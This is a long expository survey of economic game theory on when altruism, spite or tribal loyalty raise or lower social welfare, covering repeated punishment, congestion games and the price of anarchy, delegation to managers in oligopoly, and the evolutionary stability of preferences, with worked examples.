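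If both players have a weight of 0.5, defecting against a player who punishes is worth −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, and punishing is worth −1.5. Defecting is also best against the other two actions, so both players defect in the second round whatever happened in the first. With no threat of punishment left, they defect in the first round too, and W is 12. Changing one player's weight is enough, because a selfish player also does best by defecting against someone who is sure to defect.

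The threat lasts as long as r is at most 1/3. At 1/3, a player who faces punishment is indifferent between punishing and defecting. When r is above 3/4, both players cooperate in both rounds without any threat, and W reaches 16. Moderate altruism does worst here, but selfish players reach 14 only if they coordinate on the right plan. They could also end up in the equilibrium where both punish in both rounds, for a total of −4, which moderate altruism rules out.

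Altruism that depends on how people have treated each other can also create a threat. Selfish players who repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times defect in every round, because nothing can deter defection in the last round and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, assume instead that cooperating gradually makes defection less attractive. Players who have cooperated may then be willing to cooperate in late rounds, and the threat of losing this cooperation can deter defection at the start.

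### When the punishment itself gets milder

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a weight of 0.2 left the punishment unchanged because both players still defected. In many situations, though, altruists treat each other better even after cooperation has broken down, so a player who cheats has less to fear. Bernheim and Stark showed this with a repeated sharing game, which Alger and Weibull reproduce.

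Two people each have one unit of a different good, and each decides how much to keep and gives the rest to the other. A person's material payoff is the fourth root of (amount kept × amount received). The best arrangement is for both to keep half, which gives each about 0.71. In a single round, a selfish person keeps 99%, the most the rules allow. Two people with weight r each keep 1/(1 + r), or 90% when r is 1/9.

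If the players repeat the game and return to the single-round equilibrium after anyone cheats, their incentives, measured by their own preferences, are as follows:

| | r = 0 | r = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain from cheating | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Loss in each later round | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Patience needed to sustain equal sharing | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Altruism reduces the gain from cheating by about a third, but it reduces the punishment by more than half. Two people with a patience of 0.3 could therefore share equally if they were selfish, but not if they each had an altruism weight of 1/9. Alger and Weibull say the patience needed rises by 40%, but their formula gives about 33%. At r = 0.5, the patience needed rises to 0.39.

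The punishment is milder because mildly altruistic people do better without cooperation, getting 0.55 each while selfish people get 0.32. Altruism therefore helps people who are too impatient to cooperate in either case. It harms only those who are patient enough to cooperate when selfish but not when altruistic.

Povey reports that Bernheim and Stark also proved that the outcome of a repeated game comes arbitrarily close to the best one as altruism becomes perfect. Povey also quotes Stark (1989), who compares the formation of altruism to the rising of bread dough. If altruism has to form gradually, however, a group may have to go through a period in which everyone is worse off before the gains arrive.

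### How much altruism makes punishment work best?

Bernheim and Stark's players punish by going back to what they would do in a single round. Povey's *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (2012) instead examines what happens if a society uses the best punishments available to it.

In his model, one islander at a time finishes a bottle of beer and either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into someone else's garden. A thrown bottle lowers the garden owner's payoff by 1. Walking lowers the walker's own payoff by an amount that varies from one occasion to the next, and in the simplest case is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Since this amount is never more than 1, W is highest if nobody throws. The islanders can punish a thrower by throwing their own bottles into the thrower's garden.

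Povey identifies three effects of altruism. The *temptation effect* is that an altruist gains less from harming others. An islander with weight r who faces the longest possible walk gains only 1 − r by throwing. The *severity effect* is that an altruist minds some punishments less. If every later bottle lands in the offender's garden, each one costs the offender 1 but saves someone else a walk, which costs 1/2 on average, so the offender's loss is 1 − r/2. Fines have a similar effect if the money goes to people the offender cares about. Nobody throws in the first place if

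1 − r ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × (1 − r/2).

Selfish islanders need a patience of 0.5 to satisfy this, and the requirement falls as r rises, because temptation shrinks faster than severity.

The *willingness effect* works in the opposite direction. Someone standing right next to the bin saves nothing by throwing a bottle at an offender, and an altruist doesn't want to hurt the offender. The others therefore have to threaten to make anyone who refuses the next target. The refuser would then lose 1 per bottle, but the old offender would be spared the same amount, so the refuser's net loss is 1 − r per bottle. The threat is strong enough only if r ≤ δ.

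The two conditions meet at r = δ = 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42. This is Povey's socially optimal level of altruism when the cost of walking is uniformly distributed. With more altruism than this, the islanders are less willing to punish, so they need more patience to keep every bottle out of the gardens. The patience required approaches 1 as the altruism weight approaches 1 from below.

Povey's optimum is the level of altruism at which a *perfect* record is possible for the widest range of patience. It is not the level that gives the highest W for islanders of any given patience. Near full altruism, the perfect outcome breaks down, but the result is almost as good. At r = 0.9, islanders who never punish anyone throw a bottle only if the walk would cost more than 0.9. The average loss to W is then 0.005 per bottle, compared with 0.5 among selfish islanders who never punish. Losses are more serious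 at intermediate levels, where people are too kind to punish but still selfish enough to throw quite often. At r = 0.5 without punishment, the average loss is 0.125.

### Altruists and reciprocators

In all these models, altruists care about others regardless of how the others behave. But many people care about those who do their share and resent those who don't, which economists call *reciprocity*. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, combine reciprocity with unconditional altruism in one model.

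Each of n people contributes an effort e between 0 and 1 to a common project. Everyone receives φ times the total effort and pays e²/2 for their own. After seeing the contributions, each person can pay to harm any of the others. The weight a person puts on someone who contributed e is

a + λ(2e − 1),

where a is unconditional altruism and λ is the strength of reciprocity. Someone who contributes fully gets a weight of a + λ, and someone who contributes nothing gets a − λ. People punish only those whose weight is negative, so a contributor escapes punishment by giving at least

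½ (1 − a/λ).

This threshold falls as a rises. Over a certain range, everyone contributes just enough to avoid punishment, so more altruism means smaller contributions.

For example, when n = 10, φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, the paper's formulas give the following equilibria, in which no one has to punish.

| Unconditional altruism a | Contribution per person | Material payoff per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
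| 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.38 |

At a = 0.08, people contribute exactly what selfish people would if there were no punishment. Above that, they give more than the threshold because they value what the project does for the others, but contributions return to their original level only when a reaches about 0.67. Because Hwang and Bowles apply a to the average of the others' payoffs, 0.08 in a group of ten corresponds to an altruism weight r of less than 0.01, and 0.67 to about 0.07. In the usual units, all this happens at very low levels of altruism.

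One reply to the worry about weak punishment is that better people could be more reciprocal rather than more lenient. In the example, if a is 0.04 and λ doubles to 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.45 and so do contributions. But stronger reciprocity also makes the group rely more on punishment, so additional unconditional altruism does harm over a wider range. With λ at 0.4, contributions keep falling until a reaches 0.16 instead of 0.08.

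Hwang and Bowles suggest that altruism and reciprocity might work better in different people. If altruists never punish, making them more altruistic can't weaken their punishments, and reciprocators can still punish those who contribute too little. This is a conjecture that they haven't analysed in detail. They did analyse groups that mix selfish people with people who have both motives. The harmful range remains in these groups under the conditions they set, one of which is that more than a quarter of the group has both motives.

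The model depends on why people punish. Hwang and Bowles assume that people punish for retribution, not to change anyone's behaviour. They cite an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which more altruistic students spent less on punishing low contributors, which fits their mechanism. But people who punish strategically, to improve behaviour, might punish more as they become more altruistic, because they value what the rest of the group will gain. Altruism could also make people angrier at a free rider on behalf of those who lose out. Hwang and Bowles accept that either possibility could offset the harm, though they consider strategic punishment implausible on the evidence.

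Researchers also disagree about how much cooperation depends on this kind of punishment. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but questions what these experiments show about life outside the laboratory. If groups mostly keep order by other means, it matters less if people become more lenient towards free riders. Hwang and Bowles note, for example, that if people rewarded high contributors instead of punishing low ones, more altruism could not reduce contributions.

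## Traffic and other shared resources: how bad the worst case gets

Drivers on a busy road can rarely punish one another, but every car slows down the rest. Game theorists model such situations as *congestion games*. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. Total welfare W is minus the total cost, so in traffic W rises when total travel time falls.

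For example, suppose four people drive to the same town. A trip on the main road takes 10 minutes for every car on it, so with three cars each trip takes 30 minutes. Two drivers have no other route. Mara also has a detour that always takes 41 minutes, and Tom has one that always takes 31. If everyone is selfish, Mara uses the main road, because even with all four cars on it her trip would take only 40 minutes. Tom then takes his detour, and the four trips total 3 × 30 + 31 = 121 minutes. The lowest possible total is 112 minutes, which requires both Mara and Tom to take their detours.

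The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The only selfish equilibrium here has a total cost of 121 minutes, and the lowest possible is 112, so the price of anarchy is 121/112, or about 1.08. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds.

If all four drivers have an altruism weight above 0.55, Mara takes her detour, because it makes her trip 11 minutes longer but saves the two drivers without alternatives a total of 20 minutes. Tom stays on his detour, and the price of anarchy falls to 1.

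### How altruists get stuck

In other networks, altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse. Much of the research assumes *linear* delays, which consist of a fixed time plus a fixed amount for each user. When all players are selfish, the price of anarchy for games with linear delays is 5/2. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, show that when all players have the same altruism weight r, it is exactly

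(5 + 4r) / (2 + r).

The formula gives 2.5 at r = 0, 2.8 at r = 0.5 and 3 at r = 1. They credit it to Caragiannis and colleagues (2010), who used a different notation for altruism.

A three-driver version of their example shows how this happens. Each driver has a bridge and a lane close to home. Every bridge takes 3 minutes per car on it, and every lane takes 2. Each driver can take a short route over their own bridge and lane, or a long route over the other two drivers' bridges and the next driver's lane. If all three take their short routes, each trip takes 5 minutes and the total is 15. If all three take their long routes, every bridge carries two cars and every lane carries one, so each trip takes 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 minutes and the total is 42.

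Suppose all three are on their long routes and one of them considers switching. Her own bridge would then carry three cars and her lane two, so her trip would take 9 + 4 = 13 minutes, one minute less than before. One of the other drivers would lose 2 minutes, because he already uses her lane. The third driver's time would not change, because he would gain as much on one bridge as he lost on another. A driver with an altruism weight above 1/2 therefore stays on the long route. If all three switched together, each would save 9 minutes, but no driver can make that happen alone.

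In this network, the short route is faster for each driver whatever the others do, so selfish drivers would reach the lowest total, 15. As with Corts's two students, altruism creates a coordination problem that selfish people don't have.

Chen and colleagues explain that a change of route can affect many people, so altruists have more reasons not to change, and more outcomes are equilibria. Some of these extra equilibria may be good. The *price of stability* is the same ratio as the price of anarchy, but for the best equilibrium instead of the worst. With linear delays, it is at most 2/(1 + r). This limit falls from 2 to 1 as r rises from 0 to 1, while the price of anarchy rises.

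### How to prove a limit on the worst case

The proof uses a *smoothness* argument, which Roughgarden developed for selfish players and Chen and colleagues extended to altruists. In equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone to the route they would take in the best outcome. So for each player,

own cost now ≤ own cost after switching + r × (added cost to the others).

Summing these inequalities over all players gives the total equilibrium cost on the left-hand side. If the right-hand side never exceeds λ times the lowest possible total cost plus μ times the total equilibrium cost, where μ is below 1, then the total equilibrium cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the minimum.

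With linear delays, we can find λ and μ by looking at one road at a time. Take a road with a delay of one minute per car, which x drivers use in equilibrium and y drivers use in the best outcome. A driver who switches to it alone has a delay of at most x + 1 and adds a minute for each of the x drivers already there. A driver who leaves it saves a minute for each of the other x − 1. The road therefore adds at most

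(x + 1 + rx)y − r(x − 1)x

to the right-hand side. For whole numbers x and y, this is never more than

(5 + 4r)/3 × y² + (1 − r)/3 × x².

The total delay on the road is y² in the best outcome and x² in equilibrium. So λ is (5 + 4r)/3, μ is (1 − r)/3, and λ/(1 − μ) is the formula above. The two expressions are equal when x = 2 and y = 1, and when x = y = 1. These are the numbers of cars on the bridges and on the lanes in the three-driver example.

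The result also covers players who randomise. It covers players who never settle down too, as long as each player does at least as well on average, by their own preference, as if they had always taken their best single route.

### Other kinds of shared resources

The effect of altruism on the worst case depends on the kind of game. The table shows the limits that Chen and colleagues give when all players have the same weight.

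| Type of game | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear delays, any combination of resources | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear delays, everyone picks one resource from the same set | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Linear delays, very many small players | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Cost sharing among n players | n | 2n | No limit |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The worst result is for *cost-sharing games*, in which the users of each facility split its fixed cost evenly. The price of anarchy in these games is n/(1 − r). For example, suppose ten households share an old heating system that costs 20 a month, or 2 each, although a new one would cost only 1 a month for all of them together. A household that switched alone would pay 1 instead of 2, so a selfish household would switch. But the other nine would then pay 2 more between them. A household with a weight of 0.5 counts that as 1, which cancels its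 saving, so it has no reason to switch. If r is 1, the households may keep the old system however expensive it is, because the first to leave would add the cost of the new system to the total without reducing the cost of the old one.

In *utility games*, total welfare depends on which facilities the players provide, and duplicates add nothing. Suppose one doctor can serve the north or the south of a town, and another can serve the north or stay at home. If the first serves the north and the second stays at home, only half the town has a doctor. Neither can improve this alone, because the north loses its doctor if the first moves south, and the second would only duplicate the first by serving the north. They may therefore remain at half the possible welfare, whatever weight they put on each other's payoffs. In games of this kind, the best possible welfare is at most 2 times the welfare of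 any outcome where no player gains by changing their choice alone, even if the players' weights differ.

Altruism helps when everyone picks one resource from the same set, such as one of several parallel roads. If each additional car adds at least as much to a road's total delay as the car before it, fully altruistic drivers who don't randomise always reach the lowest total delay. As long as moving one car to another road would lower the total, some altruist will want to move, and once no such move remains, no other arrangement is better. In the network of bridges, by contrast, an improvement required at least two drivers to change routes at the same time.

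But randomising can remove this benefit. Suppose ten drivers each pick at random from ten identical roads, and each road has a delay of one minute per car. The expected total delay is 19 minutes, while the lowest possible is 10. No driver can lower the expected total by choosing a particular road, so this is an equilibrium at any level of altruism.

When there are very many drivers, equal altruism improves the worst case on any network, provided that each road meets the same condition on total delay. An altruistic driver then minimises her own delay plus r times the rate at which extra traffic slows everyone else. Chen and colleagues show that the equilibrium minimises a quantity Φ, which always lies between r times the total delay and the total delay. The total delay in equilibrium is therefore at most Φ/r. Since no other arrangement has a lower Φ, this is at most 1/r times the lowest possible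 total delay. For linear delays, the exact limit is 4/(3 + 2r − r²) times the lowest possible total.

All these figures concern the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a class, so the rise from 2.5 to 3 does not mean that more altruistic drivers would raise travel times on a typical road network. The worst network also changes with r. In the three-driver example, the ratio reaches the limit only if a bridge takes 1 + r times as long per car as a lane. Altruists might also settle on their best equilibrium instead of their worst. Chen and colleagues say they know of no systematic study of which happens in practice.

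### Altruists among selfish people

In the first example, total travel time rises if Mara becomes fully altruistic, with a weight of 1, while the other three drivers stay selfish. She takes her detour, and if nobody else reacted, the total would fall from 121 minutes to 112. But the main road now carries only two cars, so Tom can get to town in 30 minutes on it instead of 31 on his detour. He switches, and the total becomes 3 × 30 + 41 = 131. Mara's trip is 11 minutes longer than before, and the space she freed up saves Tom only one minute. If Tom had also been fully altruistic, he would have stayed on his detour, because joining the main road would add a combined 20 minutes to the other drivers' trips.

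For linear delays, Chen and colleagues prove a limit that depends only on the highest weight h and the lowest weight l among the players:

(5 + 2h + 2l) / (2 − h + 2l).

With one full altruist among selfish drivers, the worst case is at most 7 and may be milder, compared with 2.5 if all drivers are selfish and 3 if all are altruists. On parallel roads with linear delays, the upper limit falls as more drivers become altruistic. If a share p are full altruists, the rest are selfish, and nobody chooses a route at random, the limit is (4 − 2p)/(3 − p), which is 1.2 when half are altruists.

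When there are very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, and all have a weight of 0.9, total travel time is at most 1/0.9 (about 1.11) times the minimum. This holds on any network, however delays depend on traffic. If 90% of drivers are full altruists and 10% are selfish, the average weight is still 0.9, but there is no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues take this from a result by Bonifaci and colleagues (2007), which applies even if all drivers have the same start and destination.

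Unequal altruism can also leave a game without any equilibrium in which players don't randomise. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik find that, in general, such equilibria often don't exist. They always exist when delays are linear, because whenever a player switches to a route they prefer, the same quantity falls, so the switching must eventually stop.

### When can a minority or a majority of altruists do harm?

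*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* examines mixed populations outside traffic. Everyone in a large population either cooperates or defects and gets the average payoff from meeting the others at random. Some people are selfish. The others are full altruists who choose whichever action would raise average welfare. Let R be the payoff when both people cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. If a share u of the population cooperates, average welfare is

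(R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

The paper proves that altruists can lower welfare only if this function is convex, so that each additional cooperator does more good, or less harm, than the one before. This requires R + P to be at least S + T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier sections, R + P is 4 and S + T is 5, so adding altruists to a selfish population can't lower welfare.

The paper's example of harm is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. Selfish people all defect, which gives an average of 20. As cooperation spreads, the average first falls, because most cooperators meet defectors and get 1. It reaches its lowest point, about 16, when 47% cooperate, and then rises to 21 when everyone does. At the lowest point, altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. So if altruists make up at least 47% of the population, 47% cooperation is an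 equilibrium, and average welfare is 20% lower than when everyone is selfish.

This equilibrium is unstable, since one more cooperator would give all the altruists a reason to cooperate. However, the payoffs also allow a loss at a stable equilibrium. If half the population are altruists and all of them cooperate, the average is 16, and any altruist who defected would lower it further. The selfish half always defect, and altruists who all cooperate raise the average above 20 only if they make up more than 94% of the population.

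This loss also occurs only if many people start cooperating at the same time. If everyone is defecting and half of them become altruistic, no one wants to be the first to cooperate, so the average stays at 20.

The paper measures harm by comparing the worst equilibrium with altruists to the best equilibrium without them. This comparison is fair in a Prisoner's Dilemma because selfish people have only one equilibrium. In a game where selfish people could end up at either a good or a bad equilibrium, the measure would show harm even with no altruists.

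The paper cites Brown (2021) for the finding mentioned earlier, that the worst case can arise when exactly half of the drivers are altruistic. This finding applies to *series-parallel* networks, where roads are joined end to end or side by side, and the loss is larger when delays rise more steeply with traffic. The paper also cites a guarantee that even a partial share of altruists improves the outcome. This guarantee requires that delays are linear, the network is of a simpler kind and every driver can use every road.

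### Caring only about one's own group

Altruism can also be limited to a player's own group. Han, Soloviev and Wang (2019), in *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare*, divide players into "tribes". Each player counts the costs or payoffs of everyone in their own tribe equally and ignores everyone else's. In traffic games with linear delays, the price of anarchy is 5/2 for selfish drivers, 3 for full altruists and 4 for drivers split into two or more tribes.

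Their worst case includes situations like this one. A red driver and a blue driver share a road that takes 10 minutes per car, so each needs 20 minutes. A second red driver and a second blue driver share a faster road that takes 5 minutes per car, so each needs 10 minutes. If the first red driver moves to the faster road, the times change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red driver who moves | 20 | 15 |
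| Blue driver left on the slower road | 20 | 10 |
| Red driver on the faster road | 10 | 15 |
| Blue driver on the faster road | 10 | 15 |
| All four drivers | 60 | 55 |
| Red drivers only | 30 | 30 |

A selfish driver would move to save 5 minutes, and a full altruist would move because total travel time would fall by 5 minutes. A tribal driver has no reason to move, because the other red driver would lose the 5 minutes she saves.

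The same kind of loss can occur without traffic, even when only one person has a choice. Han and colleagues study people who divide their effort between relationships. In an example adapted from theirs, someone can spend a free hour with a relative or a stranger. An hour with the relative is worth 1 to each of them, and an hour with the stranger is worth 1.9 to each. A selfish person chooses the stranger, since 1.9 is more than 1, and a full altruist does too, since 3.8 is more than 2. Someone who cares equally about themselves and their relative, but not about the stranger, compares 2 with 1.9 and chooses the relative. W is then 2 instead of 3.8. The price of anarchy in this type of game is 1 for selfish people and for full altruists, and 2 for tribes.

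Han and colleagues mostly assume that members of a tribe can't coordinate their actions. In the games about relationships, though, the bad equilibria persist even if whole tribes can change their behaviour together. The researchers do not prove that tribalism is always worse, and they suspect that it is not worse in a game about forming opinions.

### How much altruism makes the best outcome an equilibrium?

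In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add a share α of total welfare to each player's own payoff. The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest α at which a best possible outcome becomes an equilibrium in which no player randomises. As before, this α corresponds to an altruism weight of α/(1 + α). In the first traffic example, Mara must be willing to lose 11 minutes to save others 20, so the required weight is 0.55 and the selfishness level is 1.22.

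Apt and Schäfer also calculate the level for a *public goods game*. Each of n people decides how much of a fixed sum to contribute, and an organiser multiplies the contributions by c and shares the result equally. When c is between 1 and n, the selfishness level is

(1 − c/n) / (c − 1).

With ten people and a multiplier of 2, the selfishness level is 0.8, which corresponds to a weight of 0.44. With a hundred people it is 0.98, because each contributor gets back less of their own contribution. A higher multiplier lowers the level. Apt and Schäfer point out that experiments show the same pattern of free riding. The price of anarchy in this game equals the multiplier, c, whatever the size of the group.

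A low selfishness level does not imply a low price of anarchy, because the selfishness level indicates when a best outcome can last, but not whether people will reach it. In the network with three bridges, the best outcome is an equilibrium even for selfish drivers, so the selfishness level is 0. Yet drivers with weights above 1/2 can still get stuck at a total of 42 minutes instead of 15.

A high selfishness level also does not mean that altruism achieves little. Apt and Schäfer find that the level is infinite for firms that choose how much to produce. If the price is 12 minus total output, two firms earn the most together, 36, when each makes 3 units. At that point, each firm could raise its own profit by making slightly more, with almost no effect on joint profit, so any weight below 1 on the other firm's profit is too low to make this exact outcome an equilibrium. But if both firms have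 a weight of 0.9, each makes 3.08 units and together they earn 35.98.

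## When preferences are themselves chosen or selected

The models so far take preferences as given. But people often hand decisions to managers, lawyers or negotiators whose aims differ from their own, and natural selection or imitation can make some preferences more common than others. Because other agents respond to what they know about an agent's preference, the preference can raise that agent's material payoff even though the agent isn't trying to maximise that payoff.

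Thomas Schelling described this effect in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An extortionist might not want to carry out a threat that has failed, because violence no longer brings any profit. Employing a sadist, who would carry it out anyway, makes the threat credible. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) applies the idea to a firm that wants to keep a competitor out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firm B earns 10 while it has a market to itself. If firm A enters, B can share the market, which gives B 4 and A 3, or start a price war, which gives B 2 and A −2. An owner who cares about profit would share, so A enters. If the owner has put a manager in charge who would rather fight, A stays out and B keeps its 10 without a price war.

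An altruist can also do better, even by altruistic standards, by putting a less altruistic agent in charge. Instead of locking her savings away, the mother in the earlier example could hand them to a trustee who never pays out, and her son would save. With an altruism weight of 0.5, she would then get 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 by her own preference, compared with 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 11 if she kept the savings and rescued him.

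### Managers with a reason to sell more

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first decides how to pay a manager. The managers see both contracts and then choose how much to produce. A manager's pay rises with

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

Because profit is revenue minus cost, this equals revenue minus α times cost. If α is below 1, the manager acts as if production were cheaper than it is.

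Let the price be a − Q, where Q is total output, and let each unit cost c. Suppose the contracts lower the costs that the two managers perceive by d₁ and d₂ per unit. Firm 1 then produces (a − c + 2d₁ − d₂)/3, and each unit brings in (a − c − d₁ − d₂)/3 more than it really costs. Owner 1's profit is the product of these two expressions, and it is highest when

d₁ = (a − c − d₂)/4.

If the rival's manager maximises profit, d₂ is 0 and owner 1's best choice is a cut of (a − c)/4. If both owners best-respond to each other, each cut is (a − c)/5.

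For example, if the price is 20 − Q and the unit cost is 5, then a − c is 15. A cut of a fifth of that, or 3, makes each manager act as if the unit cost were 2, which requires α = 0.4.

| Who rewards sales at α = 0.4 | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Only owner 1 | 7 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 60.5 |
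| Both owners | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 72 |

In units of (a − c)², each firm earns 0.111 if neither owner rewards sales and 0.080 if both do. If only one owner rewards sales, that owner's firm earns 0.124 and the other earns 0.071. These proportions hold for any a and c that give both firms positive output.

Each owner earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, but if both do it, they earn 36 together instead of 50. The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma over what their managers should want. Customers gain more than the owners lose, so W rises from 100 to 108 if it includes customers. Fershtman and Judd add that when the firms' costs differ, the lower-cost firm's share of output also grows, which saves production costs.

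The sales reward makes managers behave as if they were spiteful. Two managers who each put a weight of −0.5 on the rival's profit would also produce 6 units each. When the measure of the outcome includes customers, spite towards the rival improves the outcome here, just as concern for the rival worsened it in the two-firm market of the first section.

An owner could instead order the manager to produce a fixed amount, so that no rival's contract could influence the manager. Fershtman and Judd show that if owners knew demand in advance, there would be another, more profitable equilibrium in which both order the usual 5 units. They therefore assume that demand or costs are uncertain when the owners write the contracts. The owners then want managers who can react to conditions, and such managers also react to each other's incentives. The distortion disappears with only one firm, and shrinks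 towards zero as the number of firms grows.

### Competition in prices

When firms choose prices, the owners want the opposite. Suppose two firms sell different but competing products, and call the price minus the unit cost the mark-up. Each firm sells

33 − 2 × its own mark-up + its rival's mark-up.

If both managers maximise profit, each chooses a mark-up of 11 and each firm earns 242. If one firm raises its price, the other gains customers and wants to charge more too, so prices are strategic complements. An owner therefore benefits from a manager who charges a little too much. The owner can achieve this by setting α above 1, which makes the manager overestimate the cost of each sale.

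In equilibrium, each owner raises the perceived unit cost by 1.5. If only one owner does so, that firm's profit rises to 243.1 and its rival's to 250.9. If both do, the mark-ups rise to 12 and each firm earns 252. Each owner gains from the other's contract as well as its own, so they no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but customers pay more. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation moves firms that compete in quantities towards perfect competition and firms that compete in prices towards collusion.

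This contrast is partly due to the kind of contract. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that if owners have enough control over their managers' aims, the outcome is the same whether the managers choose prices or quantities. When demand is linear and unit costs are constant, owners have enough control if they can make each manager's objective a combination of the two firms' profits. In the example just given, owners would give managers who choose prices an altruism weight of 1/3 (concern for the rival) and managers who choose quantities a weight of −1/5 (spite). Both weights produce a mark-up of about 12.4, whereas profit-maximising managers would reach 11 if they chose prices and 13.2 if they chose quantities.

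All of this requires rivals to know the contracts. Fershtman and Judd argue that managers would learn one another's incentives by dealing with each other repeatedly, and that every owner wants them to. But an owner also has a reason to change the contract secretly. If firm 2 cuts its output to 4 units because it expects firm 1 to produce 7, firm 1 would earn 28 by producing 7 units but 30.25 by producing 5.5. If firm 2 suspects a secret change, the public contract loses its effect.

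*Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) estimated how executive pay depends on sales and profits and did not confirm the theory's predictions, although the estimates varied a great deal between firms and industries. Secret changes to contracts might explain this result, as might the many other purposes of executive pay.

### Which preferences spread

A preference can benefit its holder even if nobody chose it. In the *indirect evolutionary approach*, individuals act on their preferences, and preferences whose holders get higher material payoffs become more common through inheritance or imitation. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994) uses this approach and finds that the evolutionary stability of altruism depends on whether actions are strategic complements or substitutes.

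To see why, suppose one of two selfish agents is given a slightly positive altruism weight. Its action moves slightly away from the one that maximised its own payoff. Such a small change barely reduces that payoff directly, so the main effect comes from the other agent's response. If actions help others, the altruist does more. Under complements the other agent then does more too, which benefits the altruist, while under substitutes it does less. If actions harm others, as extra output harms a rival, the altruist does less. Under complements the rival then does less too, which again benefits the altruist, while under substitutes it does more. So as long as both agents' actions help, or both harm, a little altruism benefits its holder under complements and a little spite does under substitutes.

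In the quantity market above, suppose an owner lowers the manager's perceived cost by 0.15. The firm's profit would fall by less than 0.006 if the rival's output stayed fixed, but would rise by about 0.245 if the rival responded.

We can also work out where selection stops. Suppose both firms have weight r and equal outputs q. One more unit from firm 1 lowers the price by 1 and so costs firm 2 an amount q. Firm 1 therefore stops where another unit would add rq to its own profit if firm 2's output stayed fixed. But firm 2 responds to another unit by cutting back (1 + r)/2 units, which raises the price by that much and brings firm 1 another q(1 + r)/2. No other weight would earn firm 1 more when these two effects add up to zero, so

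r = −(1 + r)/2,

which gives r = −1/3. In the price market, the same reasoning gives r = 1/3. The table shows the profits.

| | Both selfish | One firm at the stable weight, the other selfish | Both at the stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities (stable weight −1/3) | 25 each | 27 and 20.3 | 21.1 each |
| Firms choose prices (stable weight 1/3) | 242 each | 243 and 253 | 255 each |

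Selection makes agents spiteful when their actions are strategic substitutes, and they all get less than selfish agents would. When their actions are strategic complements, selection makes them altruistic, and they all get more.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* instead summarises this research by whether actions help or harm others. Bester and Güth find stable altruism in a model where actions help the other agent, and Bolle and Possajennikov extend the model to explain stable spite where actions do harm. This pattern doesn't hold in every game. Contributions to a shared good help others but are usually substitutes. In the earlier two-agent example of joint changes, raising only agent 1's weight to 0.3 lowered agent 1's own payoff from 5.00 to 4.64, so selection would not favour such altruism.

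Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, extend the argument beyond altruism to any family of distortions that runs from negative through zero to positive, such as spite to altruism or underconfidence to overconfidence. In almost every game and for almost every such family, some nonzero distortion raises the material payoff of the player who has it. Selection therefore doesn't lead a population to pure payoff maximisation. The proof again compares a negligible direct loss with a larger effect on others' behaviour, and it covers equilibria in which actions can vary continuously and players do not randomise. The theorem doesn't imply that the distortion will be altruistic, or that everyone will be better off once it spreads.

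It also matters whose payoff an agent's own is compared with. In the price market, a lone altruistic firm earns 243, more than it earned when selfish but less than its rival's 253. If agents copy whichever of the two earns more, they will copy the selfish firm. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (2000) make this kind of comparison and identify games, including some with complements, in which players who care about being ahead of others earn more than the selfish players they face. Heifetz and colleagues instead compare each type's payoff with those of other types in the same role, who face the same population of opponents.

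### When others cannot see the preference

If nobody can observe an agent's preference, opponents respond only to what is typical of the population, so a rare new type does not change anyone else's behaviour. A preference for anything other than its own material payoff can then only reduce that payoff, so the best preference to have is one for material payoff itself.

Whether agents gain from knowing each other's preferences depends on how they interact. In the quantity market, two firms with the stable weight of −1/3 each make 5.6 units and earn 21.1. If preferences are hidden, a selfish newcomer would make 4.7 units against such a firm and earn 22.0, so selfishness spreads until all firms make 5 units and earn 25. Hidden preferences also lead to selfishness in the price market, but profits fall from 255 to 242.

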